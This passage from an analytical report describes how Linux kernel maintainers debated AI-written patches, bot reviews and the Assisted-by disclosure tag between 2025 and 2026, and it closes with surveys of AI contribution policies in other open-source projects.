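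According to Nogikh, by early August 2026, 9 of these patches were in the kernel, 4 more were approved and waiting, and many others were under review or discussion. He described the system as a proof of concept. Some AI-written fixes evidently satisfy maintainers, but we can't tell from these figures how precise the system is, because Nogikh doesn't say how many drafts reviewers rejected.

When the agent revises a patch, it preserves lines such as Reviewed-by and Tested-by from earlier versions. Human contributors do this too, but according to the kernel's documentation they should drop such lines if the patch has changed substantially, since the reviewer may never have seen the new code. Deciding what counts as substantial takes judgement, and Nogikh does not explain how the agent decides or whether the approving reviewer checks its decision.

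It is also unclear whose name the agent's replies would carry on a public list. Nogikh describes the agent answering questions only on the moderation list. A message that syzbot (2026) sent to such a list on 28 May 2026, after an approval command had failed, carried the bot's own name. But it was a standard error message in an exchange about a test report, so it is weak evidence of how the patch-writing agent signs its replies. In the one public discussion of a syzbot patch described next, Nogikh sent every answer on the bot's behalf from his own address. Nothing in that discussion suggests that a model drafted his replies.

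### Who is the author of a syzbot patch?

On 21 May 2026 the bot posted *[PATCH] signal* (syzbot, 2026), which added a single line to the kernel to fix a rare bug. If a program with several threads received a stop signal just as one thread was replacing the program with another, the kernel cancelled the stop but left that thread marked as due to stop. The email disclosed its origins with a From line that read "syzbot", an Assisted-by line that named two of Google's Gemini models, and links to a record of the AI job and to syzbot's documentation. Nogikh had signed off on the patch.

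Oleg Nesterov, a kernel developer, agreed with the fix but said the same clash needed more fixes and discussion. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's core filesystem code, accepted the patch less than four hours after the bot posted it.

Nogikh then asked how he should submit such patches, because Greg Kroah-Hartman had objected in reply to another syzbot patch that the bot could not be its author. Brauner suggested that Nogikh submit them under his own name, as he would with changes made by a script or by Coccinelle, a program that applies the same edit across many files. Kroah-Hartman thought the documentation was already clear. He wrote that a tool cannot sign off on a patch because a person has to take responsibility for it, both legally and technically.

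Nogikh correctly pointed out that a person had signed off on both patches. Kroah-Hartman then objected to the mismatch between author and signer. Kernel developers expect the author to be among the people who signed, so a patch the author hasn't signed makes everyone wonder what has broken. By then Nogikh had resent the patch from his own address. He had also changed syzbot so that it would add a From tag naming the person who had reviewed and approved each patch. All this happened less than an hour and a half after his first question.

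Kroah-Hartman accepted, without much enthusiasm, that the approvers would now be "the ones taking responsibility for a tool-generated patch". He wished them good luck and warned Nogikh that people might "just blindly reject" such patches. Nobody did that with this patch. Brauner accepted the second version the next day, and Nesterov, who had already approved the first, approved the second separately.

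Nogikh, in *[PATCH v2] signal*, repeats syzbot's explanation word for word, so a description that a bot had first posted as its own now had a person as its author. Syzbot's name moved to the Assisted-by line, and the footer linking to its documentation disappeared. Someone who looks only at the From line therefore learns less about the patch's origin from the corrected version. When developers of openEuler, another Linux-based operating system, copied the fix from a stable kernel, *[PATCH OLK-6.6] signal* (Nogikh) also named him as its author.

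The automated patches may handle this better than the one Nogikh resent by hand. He probably used "From tag" to mean a second From line in the message body. If so, the email would still come from syzbot, but the code history would name the person who approved the patch, so readers would learn both facts.

Brauner's comparison with scripts is convincing about responsibility, since in both cases a person decides to send the result. It is weaker about authorship, because a developer who runs a script has usually chosen the edit and can explain why it is right, whereas syzbot's approver may first see the reasoning in the model's draft. This matters less for patches, because maintainers treat the author mainly as the person who will deal with problems. In a reply, the sender's name is often the only clue to whose reasoning it contains, so a rule that puts a person's name on everything a tool writes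 would work worse there. The separate bot address that Machek proposed for AUTOSEL would have identified the tool as the sender instead.

Kroah-Hartman discussed the approver's role again in July, when someone sent three fixes for a USB driver. The submitter apologised for leaving out an attribution and explained that an LLM had found the problems and written both the patches and their descriptions. The submitter had run the build, reviewed the results, decided what to send, and accepted responsibility for it all. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Re: [PATCH 0/3] usbio*, objected that the LLM had done "_all_ the work" and that the submitter could not rely on it being correct.

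That division of labour is very close to syzbot's, but syzbot has a reproducible crash to test against, and its reviewers can send a draft back several times before the public sees it. Accepting responsibility did not reassure Kroah-Hartman in either case. He seems to want evidence that the person could have found the mistake, which a sign-off does not provide. An approver who could not find such mistakes would be close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a tool's failure with little power to prevent it. Nogikh is better placed than most because he helps build the tool and can change it, as he did that afternoon.

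### Sashiko's Reviewed-by lines

Nobody approves Sashiko's reviews before they are sent. Its code is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation, but in May 2026 its public service ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google paid for the model. By then, Sashiko had begun posting a Reviewed-by line when it found nothing wrong with a patch. Roman Gushchin, who operates it, wanted maintainers to be able to tell that a review had found no problems without visiting Sashiko's website.

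On 16 May Kozlowski told the bot to stop "faking tags". He argued that a tool cannot state anything or hold an opinion, basing this on the kernel's definition of the tag. The definition also allows any interested reviewer to offer one, and he argued that a reviewer, in English, is a person, adding later that "Hammer is not a reviewer".

Roeck knew of no written rule against AI reviewers and wanted one spelled out. Until then, he replied, this was only Kozlowski's opinion, and he would ignore Kozlowski's objections to such lines in the parts of the kernel he maintained.

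They also disagreed about how accurate Sashiko was. Kozlowski said roughly 80 to 90% of its reports were false positives. In Roeck's experience, roughly 80 to 90% were true positives, and he had seen it find many real bugs, some of them in patches that already carried a person's Reviewed-by. Neither gave a count. Both could be reporting honestly, because they maintain different kinds of code and one maintainer may call a remark a false positive where another would call it correct but unimportant. Kozlowski had also stopped reading the reviews, so later improvements would not have changed his estimate.

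Sashiko posted a Reviewed-by line when it found nothing, so a maintainer relying on that line would need to know how often Sashiko misses a bug. Even a careful count of false positives would not have measured this, so it could not have shown whether Sashiko should post the line. Roeck's examples show that Sashiko catches things human reviewers miss, but they don't show how much Sashiko itself misses.

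Gushchin defended himself with a fair comparison to Reported-by lines, which developers had used to credit tools for years. Kroah-Hartman answered that a Reported-by line shows that a problem exists. A maintainer can verify a reported bug by looking at the code, whoever found it. A review that finds no problems gives the maintainer nothing similar to check, so its value depends almost entirely on the reviewer.

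Other objections would apply even to an extremely accurate bot. Laurent Pinchart was happy for junior reviewers to offer a Reviewed-by line while they still missed problems, because they improve with practice, whereas an LLM does not learn from the exchange. Jani Nikula, who works on graphics drivers at Intel, explained that parts of the graphics code require at least two people to be involved in a change, and that Reviewed-by is one way to record this. If a bot's line counted, a developer working alone could appear to have met the requirement. This is the most practical argument in the thread because it applies whether or not machines can hold opinions.

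After pausing the lines, Gushchin quickly agreed to Kroah-Hartman's alternative, a plain sentence with a link. Later that day, in *Re: Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), Kozlowski asked him to consult a few developers before changing anything, and not to send all-clear messages to people who hadn't asked for them. Other bots also test kernel patches, and a maintainer's mailbox would fill up if each bot announced every success.

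Some developers wanted to add a new line to the code history instead. Corbet suggested "Scanned-by", and Arnaldo Carvalho de Melo suggested "AI-analysed-by". Kozlowski saw no use for either, since the project doesn't record runs of its older checking tools in the code history.

Sashiko writes under its own name, so maintainers could respond to it in opposite ways without arguing about who had written its messages. Kozlowski asked to stop receiving its emails. The developers of ext4, a widely used filesystem, first had the reviews sent only to patch authors and the maintainer. Theodore Ts'o reported that they found the false positive rate low enough to ask for the reviews on their public list. Mauro Carvalho Chehab had received only one report, which identified some real issues but came as nine replies to a thirteen-patch series. He wanted one short email instead. He said that even a tool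 with 20 to 30% of a reviewer's accuracy would be worth having if it was good at catching security holes.

An honest label also has a drawback, at least for Kozlowski. He accepted that Sashiko finds bugs, and he misses the ones it reports when he skips its mail. But he gave up on it after reading its reviews and finding them poor, so his case doesn't show that readers dismiss a message merely because a machine wrote it.

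### Park's forwarded reviews

Sashiko's reviews originally appeared only on its website, where nobody could conveniently answer them. In March 2026 Park (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] Docs/admin-guide/mm/damon* sent two small patches to DAMON's documentation, warning about a problem that Sashiko had found. He then replied to his own patches with Sashiko's review results, putting "(sashiko status)" in the subject line and opening by saying that he was forwarding the review status. The result for both patches was "ISSUES MAY FOUND". In a separate reply, he gave his own view that these were not issues.

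According to a footer, hkml, a mail program Park develops, had "generated a draft of this mail". The footer also included the command to generate it again. The draft was mostly a template filled in by an ordinary program, with the LLM's findings inserted. Few senders of machine-drafted replies could provide such a command, because running the same prompt through a model again will often produce different text. But they can still separate the sources of a message as Park did. He distinguished what Sashiko had found, what hkml had assembled and what he thought himself, so a reader could check each of them.

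Kroah-Hartman was still unhappy. He asked why Park was sending the review to everyone when anyone who wanted it could look it up, and found this especially odd because the patches were Park's own. He did not accuse Park of hiding anything, but he worried that the practice "might get crazy over time" if people forwarded the output of every new AI tool, and he asked Park to consider his audience.

Park had earlier summarised Sashiko's comments in his own words, which felt like doing the work twice. He also worried that a summary might leave something out and that other reviewers would simply believe him. These are good reasons to quote a model openly instead of rewriting its points in one's own words, and they apply equally to a developer who answers a reviewer with a model's help.

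Andrew Morton, who oversees the kernel's memory management, agreed that it was all "a bit excessive". He regarded Sashiko as a tool for authors, who should ideally deal with its findings before posting a patch. He paid only a little attention to their responses. If an author wrote "oops, let me redo", Morton waited for the next version, and if the author called the review nonsense, he took a closer look. Because he relied on the author's judgement, a model-drafted response would have misled him more than a wrong review. Park said he would send less mail to fewer people.

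The following month Park, in *[PATCH] Docs/mm/damon/maintainer-profile*, proposed a written guideline. It encouraged authors of DAMON patches to read the AI reviews and share their opinions in the thread, but to leave out most individual recipients. Sashiko reviewed the guideline too, and Park forwarded the review with his answers between its comments. Sashiko had flagged a sentence that could be read as telling people to keep sending these discussions to the stable kernel's list, the opposite of what Park meant, and he rewrote it. The review also flagged a spelling mistake that a human reader had reported about twenty minutes earlier.

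The same email began with a block of reminders from his mail program to cut down the recipients, add a short summary of his opinion and, in capitals, not forget to delete the block. He forgot to delete it and left out the summary, then apologised and supplied the summary in a follow-up. One slip can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a sender who has read a review closely enough to answer it point by point can still overlook several lines at the top of his draft.

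Senders can also label a machine-written message instead of checking it. In March Kozlowski shared a review that a developer had posted to a list under the warning "AI bot review and may be useless". The review said that a copyright year of 2026 was in the future, an error anyone reading it that month could have spotted. Ryabitsev-Prime called such mail the main reason why the review feature of b4, his tool, requires people to edit an agent's review before sending it. They have to open the text, but they can still change one word and send the rest unread. The developer's warning was honest, and similar to the one Levin now puts on AUTOSEL's explanations, but it left every subscriber to do a check that the developer could have done once. Park's labels were more useful because he included his own verdict with them.

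### How closely approvers check

Public lists preserve messages and their arrival times, so an outsider can reconstruct much of what happened. The syzbot exchange shows that syzbot's operators changed a naming rule the same day someone objected, and the Sashiko thread shows that a named operator answered for an unattended bot. Neither shows how long a person spent reading a draft. The time between a draft's arrival on the moderation list and the command approving it gives only an upper limit, because the reviewer may have been doing something else for most of it.

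Approvers' mistakes are even harder to observe. The repair for a faulty kernel patch usually includes a line naming the earlier change, so someone could follow syzbot's merged patches and count the repairs. But there were only nine patches, all still recent in August, so finding no repairs would tell us little. The count would also leave out good drafts that reviewers rejected and faults that nobody has run into yet. A better test would be to add drafts with known errors to the queue, with the approvers' agreement, and count how many they caught. This would need a safeguard to keep the bad patches off the public lists.

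As their operators describe them, none of these systems has a model write a conversational reply that a developer then approves and sends as their own words. Syzbot's explanations come closest, but they accompany code changes. Success with patches may not carry over to replies, because Syzbot's reviewers can build the proposed kernel and see whether the crash goes away. A developer who approves the sentence "we chose this order because the hardware requires it" can't test it this way and must know the hardware or look it up.

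The number of drafts matters too. If syzbot produced one patch for each of its 1,500 yearly findings, its reviewers would face about four new drafts a day, before any revisions. Tan (2026), in *[RFC] VEGA* reported in July that another tool, an LLM-driven auditor, had found hundreds of valid kernel bugs since February. Its developers did not want to flood maintainers with reports, so they first tried to fix as many bugs as they could themselves, then proposed a workflow modelled on syzbot's. Such a workflow protects the public lists only while its reviewers read each draft properly. Operators could check this by recording when a reviewer opens each draft and when they approve it.

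## The Linux kernel's disclosure rule, 2025 to 2026

The syzbot patch of May 2026 named two Gemini models to follow a written kernel rule. Kernel developers have argued about that rule since July 2025. Every version covers patches but doesn't mention the replies contributors send when defending them.

| Date | What the contributor should write | Where it goes | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
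| July 2025 | "Generated-by" with the tool's name and version, and the prompt if possible | Code history | Proposed, not adopted |
| December 2025 | "Assisted-by" with the tool's name and the model version | Code history | Adopted, released with Linux 7.0 |
| July 2026 | "Assisted-by: LLM" | Code history | Adopted by September 2026 |
| October 2026 | How the patch was made, in no fixed form | Cover letter | Agreed at a meeting; the patch removing the tag was still pending on 16 October |

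### The first proposals

In June 2025 Sasha Levin told a conference that he had used an LLM to write a kernel patch. Steven Rostedt, a maintainer who had received such a patch, learned this from a news article. He later said that if he had known, he would have examined it a little more thoroughly and caught a very minor mistake. This is his own guess in hindsight, but few other maintainers have given a concrete example of what disclosure would have changed.

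On 24 July, Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, proposed that contributors disclose any tool that generated "a substantial part of the patch (code or text)". His Generated-by line would also have covered older tools such as Coccinelle. He wanted the commit message to include the prompt where possible, so that others could learn effective techniques. He took no position on whether using AI was a good idea.

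Gilbert gave several reasons when other developers questioned the need for a tag. Some people worry about copyright and want to trace AI-written code. If one tool tends to miss a certain kind of check, a tag would let maintainers find all the code that tool had produced. Projects that ban AI-generated code sometimes import code from the kernel and would need to know whether it was AI-generated. He also hoped that having to record the tool would make careless contributors at least acknowledge using it.

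Konstantin Ryabitsev replied that a tool's name is not very informative without the version, the prompt and the context, and that the information belonged in the cover letter. In his sample disclosure, a fictional model had partly generated the series and the contributor had then heavily modified it to remove the parts where it "went completely off the deep end". The sample was a joke, but a reviewer could learn from it how much came from the model and what the person did afterwards, which Gilbert's line would not show. Ryabitsev was also open to a standard footer in the cover letter that people could search for in the archive. Corbet reported that August that Jakub Kicinski thought the information mattered only during review, so keeping it in the code history was free advertising.

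They also had trouble deciding how much help should require credit. Levin gave the example of a Rust code checker that prints a suggested fix beneath each warning, and asked whether a developer who copies the fix should credit the program, and whether the answer changes if the program applies the fix itself. Rostedt suggested treating the AI as another developer and crediting it whenever a human who gave the same help would get credit. Kees Cook, another maintainer, pointed out that the existing line for a co-author, Co-developed-by, requires that co-author's Signed-off-by, which an LLM cannot give. Levin had used Co-developed-by in his first attempt, and David Hildenbrand suggested a new line, Assisted-by, instead.

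### The December 2025 summit and the document

The question then went to the Maintainers Summit in Tokyo that December. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, describes the summit in *Leading items* (2025) as a yearly meeting of "a small group of kernel maintainers".

Levin opened the session with the points where he saw agreement. A person must be accountable for every patch, and patches that machines produce without human involvement are unwelcome. Maintainers may accept or refuse machine-generated work as they see fit, and contributors should disclose their tools in some way. Greg Kroah-Hartman later applied the first point to syzbot by insisting on a human author.

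The maintainers agreed much less about how to disclose. Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel and has the final say over it, saw no need for a tag and would have let people describe their tools in the commit message. Ryabitsev wanted the information below the three dashes, where it would stay out of the code history, but Arnd Bergmann wanted the history to include it. Torvalds accused the group of over-thinking the problem and favored encouraging disclosure without hard rules about its form.

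Theodore Ts'o warned that the project couldn't count on people to disclose AI use, because some might lie. Dan Williams answered that a rule would still show that the community values transparency. Levin expected the tools to help, because models would follow an instruction in the documentation even if their users never read it. Williams then proposed a rule that every commit message mention leprechauns. Levin finally promised to write the disclosure rule down but not to enforce it.

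Levin (2025), in *[PATCH v2] docs*, did so on 23 December. Besides the ban on AI sign-offs and the submitter's full responsibility, his document, *AI Coding Assistants*, said that contributions "should include an Assisted-by tag" in this format:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The last two fields were for optional analysis tools, and contributors were to leave out basic tools such as compilers and editors. Levin's example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. He also added a passage to the kernel's README telling any LLM that it "MUST read and follow" the new document. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the document shipped with Linux 7.0.

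Levin said the tag was meant to help "track the evolving role of AI in the development process", which is a reason to collect statistics. This caused trouble later because the maintainers who defended the tag wanted it for reviewing patches and had no interest in statistics.

In March 2026 Corbet noticed that *Submitting patches*, the main guide for contributors, didn't mention the rule. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs* added a paragraph telling anyone who had used an advanced coding tool that "you need to acknowledge that use" and that failure to do so "may impede the acceptance of your work". Syzbot's test record of a later patch shows the paragraph among the lines to be deleted, so it did enter the guide. The rule's drafter had written it as a request and had not planned to enforce it. The guide now made it an obligation, while the other document still said "should".

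### The July 2026 debate

Jori Koolstra set off the next argument when he read the document and followed its rule, adding the model's name to some clean-up patches. On 1 July Christian Brauner proposed cutting the disclosure line to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, argued that reviewers would still know to take care without what he called a "slew of metadata". A day later he suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule so that each part of the kernel could set its own.

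Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, then posted a patch to remove the requirement. In the thread, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, he argued that many people disclosed in good faith but others did not, that the tag advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information.

Kroah-Hartman disagreed with all of this. If people weren't following the rule, he wanted to get them to do so. He wanted to know when someone had used an LLM "so that I can review it as-such", but he didn't care about the product name, and contributors could make one up. He said the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. If he suspected someone had left it out, he could ask, and if they lied, "that's on them".

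Layton asked what maintainers did with the information. Laurent Pinchart said he used it to decide how to review a patch and how much priority to give it. He therefore needed a note, in any form, that he could read when the patch arrived. Kroah-Hartman said the same was true for him.

Layton responded that if the information was for reviewers, the cover letter could hold it, with more nuance and without cluttering the code history. Stoakes preferred a standard tag because maintainers can spot it and search for it more easily than "vague paragraphs". Maintainers need both a fixed phrase when sorting hundreds of emails and an explanation once they start reading a patch. Ryabitsev's footer from the year before, placed under a sentence or two of prose, would have provided both.

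Hildenbrand complained instead that he couldn't tell from a missing tag whether the contributor had used an LLM, partly because the document only used the word "should". When the tag was there, he still didn't know how they had used the LLM, which was what he cared about. Stoakes still thought the tag had some value, because it let maintainers start a conversation with people who admitted using an LLM and point the others to the rules.

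Stoakes had faced this problem in March, when he complained that a newcomer had ignored the guidance on disclosing tools. A written rule makes that complaint easier to justify, but a maintainer can cite it only after establishing that the person used an LLM. In March, that took a public accusation and a partial confession. His argument also supports having a rule of some kind, which could require a sentence in the cover letter just as well as a tag.

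Boris Burkov doubted that contributors meant the same thing by the tag. He listed seven kinds of help, from having an LLM write a whole patch in one go to reading the AI summary above web search results. He used the tag when an LLM had written the code, even if he had then checked it line by line. He didn't use it when an LLM had only helped him explore designs, track down a bug or review his own patch, because by that standard nearly every patch would need the tag. A stricter contributor would tag those patches too, so two patches made in the same way could be labelled differently even though both contributors acted in good faith.

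Ts'o objected to naming models because some developers work with unreleased products whose names may be confidential. He also observed that the program around the model, such as Claude Code, was starting to matter too, which is an argument for recording more detail. Mauro Carvalho Chehab replied that he saw no more reason to credit an LLM than a compiler or a favourite search engine. He thought bad AI patches were easy to recognise because their descriptions read as if a former literature professor had just become a junior programmer. He suggested that Sashiko could add a warning label if maintainers wanted one.

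Chehab's confidence is hard to share because, in the disputes over style described earlier, experienced developers read the same text in opposite ways. His better suggestion was to require that a person write each patch, or review and modify it, and be able to understand exactly what it does and why. Requiring modification is a weak safeguard, because changing one variable name would satisfy it. Requiring understanding is closer to what maintainers were asking for, and they can test it by asking questions.

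Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. He wanted the project to either seriously enforce the rule or drop it, because "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful".

### The shorter tag

Several people tried to have developers state in the tag how the LLM had helped. Pinchart was willing to support `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases`, with the document rewritten to match. Another suggestion, which Brauner quoted, ended in "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". The developers postponed the question and kept Brauner's shorter line, which most of them could accept.

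Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* resubmitted Brauner's change on 22 July, but he was nervous about it because he didn't think it was his role to set such a policy. He asked the kernel's technical advisory board, where the document had originated, whether it agreed. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before accepting them, and asked whether the shorter form would be enough to end that. The count of 706 therefore understates how many contributors disclosed.

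The change was merged. In a copy of the kernel source from September 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* has the new wording, and its example is now `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse`. Layton had pointed out in July that checkpatch, the script that checks patches for formatting mistakes, flagged the short form, so a contributor who followed the new instruction could get a warning.

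Leaving out the model's name addressed the concerns about advertising and about Ts'o's confidential products. But it also defeated one of Gilbert's original reasons for a tag, because nobody can use "LLM" to find the patches that one faulty tool produced. Hildenbrand still couldn't tell from the tag how a contributor had used the model.

### October 2026: what the maintainers dropped

The maintainers discussed the subject again at their next summit. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes LWN's account of the outcome. The requirement to add the tag would be dropped, "but maintainers still want to know about how a patch was created". They agreed that the code history need not record this and suggested putting it in the cover letter. Ryabitsev had proposed the same thing fifteen months earlier.

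On 9 October, Levin, who had written the rule, started the list discussion on removing it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives his figures. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test release had the tag, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement, and others left the tag out on purpose. Levin had expected the tools to read the documentation for their users, but this had evidently not worked well.

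The tagged share had roughly doubled since Corbet's count in July. Contributors may have become more willing to disclose, perhaps because the shorter tag no longer named a product, or they may have been using LLMs more. Nobody knows how many of the untagged commits involved an LLM, so the figures can't show whether compliance was getting better or worse. Either way, maintainers couldn't assume that a person had written an untagged patch.

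Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported removing it. Pinchart had said in July that he didn't need a tag to decide how to review a patch, but he now argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some people chose not to meet them.

Several headlines made this sound like the end of disclosure. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) relayed a report that people "no longer have to declare their LLM usage". Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gave the same impression. Posch wrote that the maintainers had decided to "fully drop" the requirement to mark such commits, which is true of the tag.

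The headlines leave out that maintainers still wanted the information. They were also premature, because Levin's change was still a proposal on 16 October, according to Linuxiac. The change left a companion document on generated content untouched. As a reply to Layton's July patch pointed out, that document "still clearly requests" that contributors disclose code-generation tools, whether or not the tag exists. The September version of *AI Coding Assistants* refers readers to the companion document.

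The headlines are still partly right. A contributor can easily see whether a required line is missing, but it is harder to know whether a cover letter has explained enough. "Maintainers still want to know" is also weaker than "you need to acknowledge that use". If nobody adds the new expectation to *Submitting patches*, newcomers will be even less likely to hear about it than they were to hear about the tag.

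Moving the disclosure to the cover letter also makes it harder to find later, because anyone looking for AI-assisted code would have to search years of archived email instead of the code history. At the 2025 summit, Rostedt had worried that a court might rule that a model violates copyright after the kernel had already accepted code from it. Kroah-Hartman thought the sign-off covered the legal side. Ts'o added that developers could already submit code without their employer's permission, and that this had almost never caused trouble.

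LPAR went too far in arguing that nobody in the US can enforce the kernel's licence if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel AI generated. It based this on the US Copyright Office's expectation that people who register a work identify its AI-generated parts. But the tag never showed which lines an LLM had written, and the kernel contains decades of code written before LLMs were available. LPAR's simpler complaint, that it will be harder to find out whether LLM-generated code introduced a serious defect, is fair.

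### Torvalds on AI as a tool

According to Brown (2027), in the magazine column *Zack's Kernel News*, Torvalds has consistently maintained that AI is no different from any other tool. In the October discussion he called the concept of "don't use AI for X" idiotic. He suggested sarcastically that the project also forbid compilers and make developers write assembly code to prove they understood their programs. He cares that developers do their best and understand what they are doing.

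Torvalds uses AI tools himself. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* reports a 23-fold speed-up in a synthetic test. According to LWN, as quoted by LPAR, he ends each session with an automated clean-up that takes a couple of hours and checks, among other things, that the code matches its comments.

His argument against bans is good, but its implications for disclosure, which he had wanted to encourage in 2025, are less clear. Rostedt holds that a contributor should "most definitely" mention Coccinelle or any other tool that generated a patch, and Cook pointed to an existing kernel guideline that researchers should describe their tools. If an LLM is a tool like these, contributors should mention it too. However, Ryabitsev had replied to Gilbert that the kernel takes in a lot of automatically generated code that nobody labels, so existing practice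 doesn't settle whether contributors should disclose LLM use.

The comparison with compilers also has a weakness. Reviewers normally read the developer's source code rather than the compiler's output, but with an LLM they read the output itself and may mistake its reasoning for the contributor's. Compilers also don't increase the number of patches waiting for review. In November a reviewer of memory-management code stepped back from the work, saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. That is one person's experience, and a disclosure rule would not have reduced the number of patches, though it might have helped reviewers decide which to read first.

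Torvalds's standard is that developers should understand their code. Maintainers can apply it only if they can find out whether a developer does, and they mostly do this by asking the developer and reading the reply.

### What the rule leaves out

The tag describes how a contributor made the patch, so readers can't infer from it who is writing the replies. No version of the rule requires a contributor who writes a driver by hand to disclose that a model answers every reviewer. If a model writes the driver, a contributor who discloses this and answers every question personally has followed the rule fully, but maintainers may well suspect that a model wrote the answers too.

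Burkov came close to raising this in July. After listing seven kinds of help, he added that "similar questions abound" when people use an LLM for the English text in a patch or in emails, but he made no proposal about it. Gilbert's phrase "code or text" would have covered a patch's description, but not the discussion that follows.

The September version of *AI Coding Assistants* comes closest to a rule about correspondence, in a nine-step procedure for assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant must try to reproduce any nontrivial bug, write a fix and test it. If it could not test something, it must "say so explicitly", because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. In the last step, it leaves the result for the human reporter to review, since "the assistant must never send anything itself".

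This text covers bug reports and fixes. If its ban on sending applied to replies, unattended agents could not post them, but a developer could still send a full AI draft after merely approving it, without disclosing the model's role. The instruction to admit what nobody has tested would be more useful to a reviewer, since a statement such as "I have not run this on hardware" helps the maintainer whoever drafted the reply.

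Rostedt also suggested in 2025 that the project document that the sign-off also means the submitter understands the code and can fix problems with it. A maintainer would then have grounds to object when a contributor just relays questions to a model, and wouldn't have to prove where the answers came from. But as Corbet noted at the time, maintainers have dealt for years with contributors who don't understand their own patches, and another sentence in the documentation seems unlikely to stop them.

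A rule for replies might also have to distinguish between questions from people and questions from bots. At the 2025 summit, Alexei Starovoitov said that contributors to his part of the kernel answer an automated reviewer's questions even though they know it is a bot, and that their answers can help improve the models. A machine-drafted answer to a bot doesn't take up a human reviewer's time, but it could spoil that feedback, and any maintainer who reads the thread may still mistake it for the contributor's own reasoning.

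Rostedt's comparison with a human helper works better for replies than any of the tags. A developer who asked a colleague to work out why a lock was necessary would normally say so or copy the colleague into the thread, but would not mention help that was only with grammar. A developer could disclose a model's help the same way, with a sentence in the body of the reply, where there are no tags for a script to check. The kernel's rules don't require this.

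## Disclosure rules in other projects and in law

Outside the kernel, hundreds of projects have written rules about AI since 2025, and most of these rules are also about code. Four surveys have examined them, but none counts how many require disclosure in an email. The closest figures come from GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. Developers there propose changes as pull requests and discuss them in comments on the same page.

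### What the surveys counted

In the largest survey, published in September 2026, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*) searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub for AI rules in dedicated policy files, contribution guides and the instruction files that coding agents read. They added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of 281 policies. Of these, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 131 (46.6%) don't mention disclosure, and 13 (4.6%) expressly say it isn't required.

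They also recorded what each policy says about "communication", which includes comments, discussions, code reviews and feedback. Of the 281 policies, 162 don't mention it. Among the other 119, 78 forbid AI, 39 permit it and 2 encourage it. About two-thirds of the policies that mention communication forbid AI for it, compared with only 15% of those that mention code. Part of this gap may exist because projects that are happy with AI-drafted comments have little reason to write a rule about them.

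The survey measures disclosure in correspondence only indirectly. The policies name 105 places where a contributor should disclose AI use, of which 68 are pull request descriptions, 28 are commit messages, 2 are comments, and none are emails. The count for comments may be low, since some policies require disclosure of all AI use without saying where. Twenty-six policies cover every subject the researchers looked for, including communication and disclosure, but their disclosure rules don't necessarily apply to what people write in discussions.

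Each of the survey's researchers classified a third of the policies, and two of them independently checked a sample of 30, agreeing on 162 of 180 judgements. That is reasonable for broad categories. A bigger limitation for this report is that projects run by email are a small part of the sample. Someone who forgets a disclosure in a GitHub comment can edit the comment to add it, but on a mailing list they have to send a second message.

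Hora and colleagues also tracked changes to 92 dedicated AI policy files. Developers created 84 of them in 2026 and have already revised about half of the 92. Only 31 of the revisions had a clear explanation, and two of those concerned correspondence. RIOT, an operating system for small devices, changed its policy to "make human communication mandatory", and another project added a "human-reply-to-human rule". A few projects evidently wrote a rule for code first and noticed the problem with replies later.

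*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), a smaller study from May 2026, found 118 policies in 1,000 popular repositories. Of these, 60 (51%) required disclosure. This is similar to the later result but only weakly confirms it, because the later study extends the same work. The count may also be too high, since one of the paper's examples of required disclosure is Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, whose policy says "We encourage disclosure". If Hora and Robbes read other policies in the same way, some of the 60 only request disclosure. They did not count rules on communication separately.

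Yang, He and Zhou (March 2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, found 37 projects with explicit AI rules among the 800 most popular repositories, then followed links between policies to find 30 more. Because they selected projects for having rules, they don't estimate how common any rule is. Their study is more useful for the reasons behind the rules. One of the seven concerns they identified is "low-value AI text" in communication. Developers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, complained that AI-written descriptions only repeat what the code change already shows. The Jaeger project, which makes a tool for tracing requests through large systems, tells contributors that "Code review is a discussion between people, not bots", which is close to Theodore Ts'o's description of kernel reviews. Yang and colleagues add that little is known about how often contributors obey disclosure rules.

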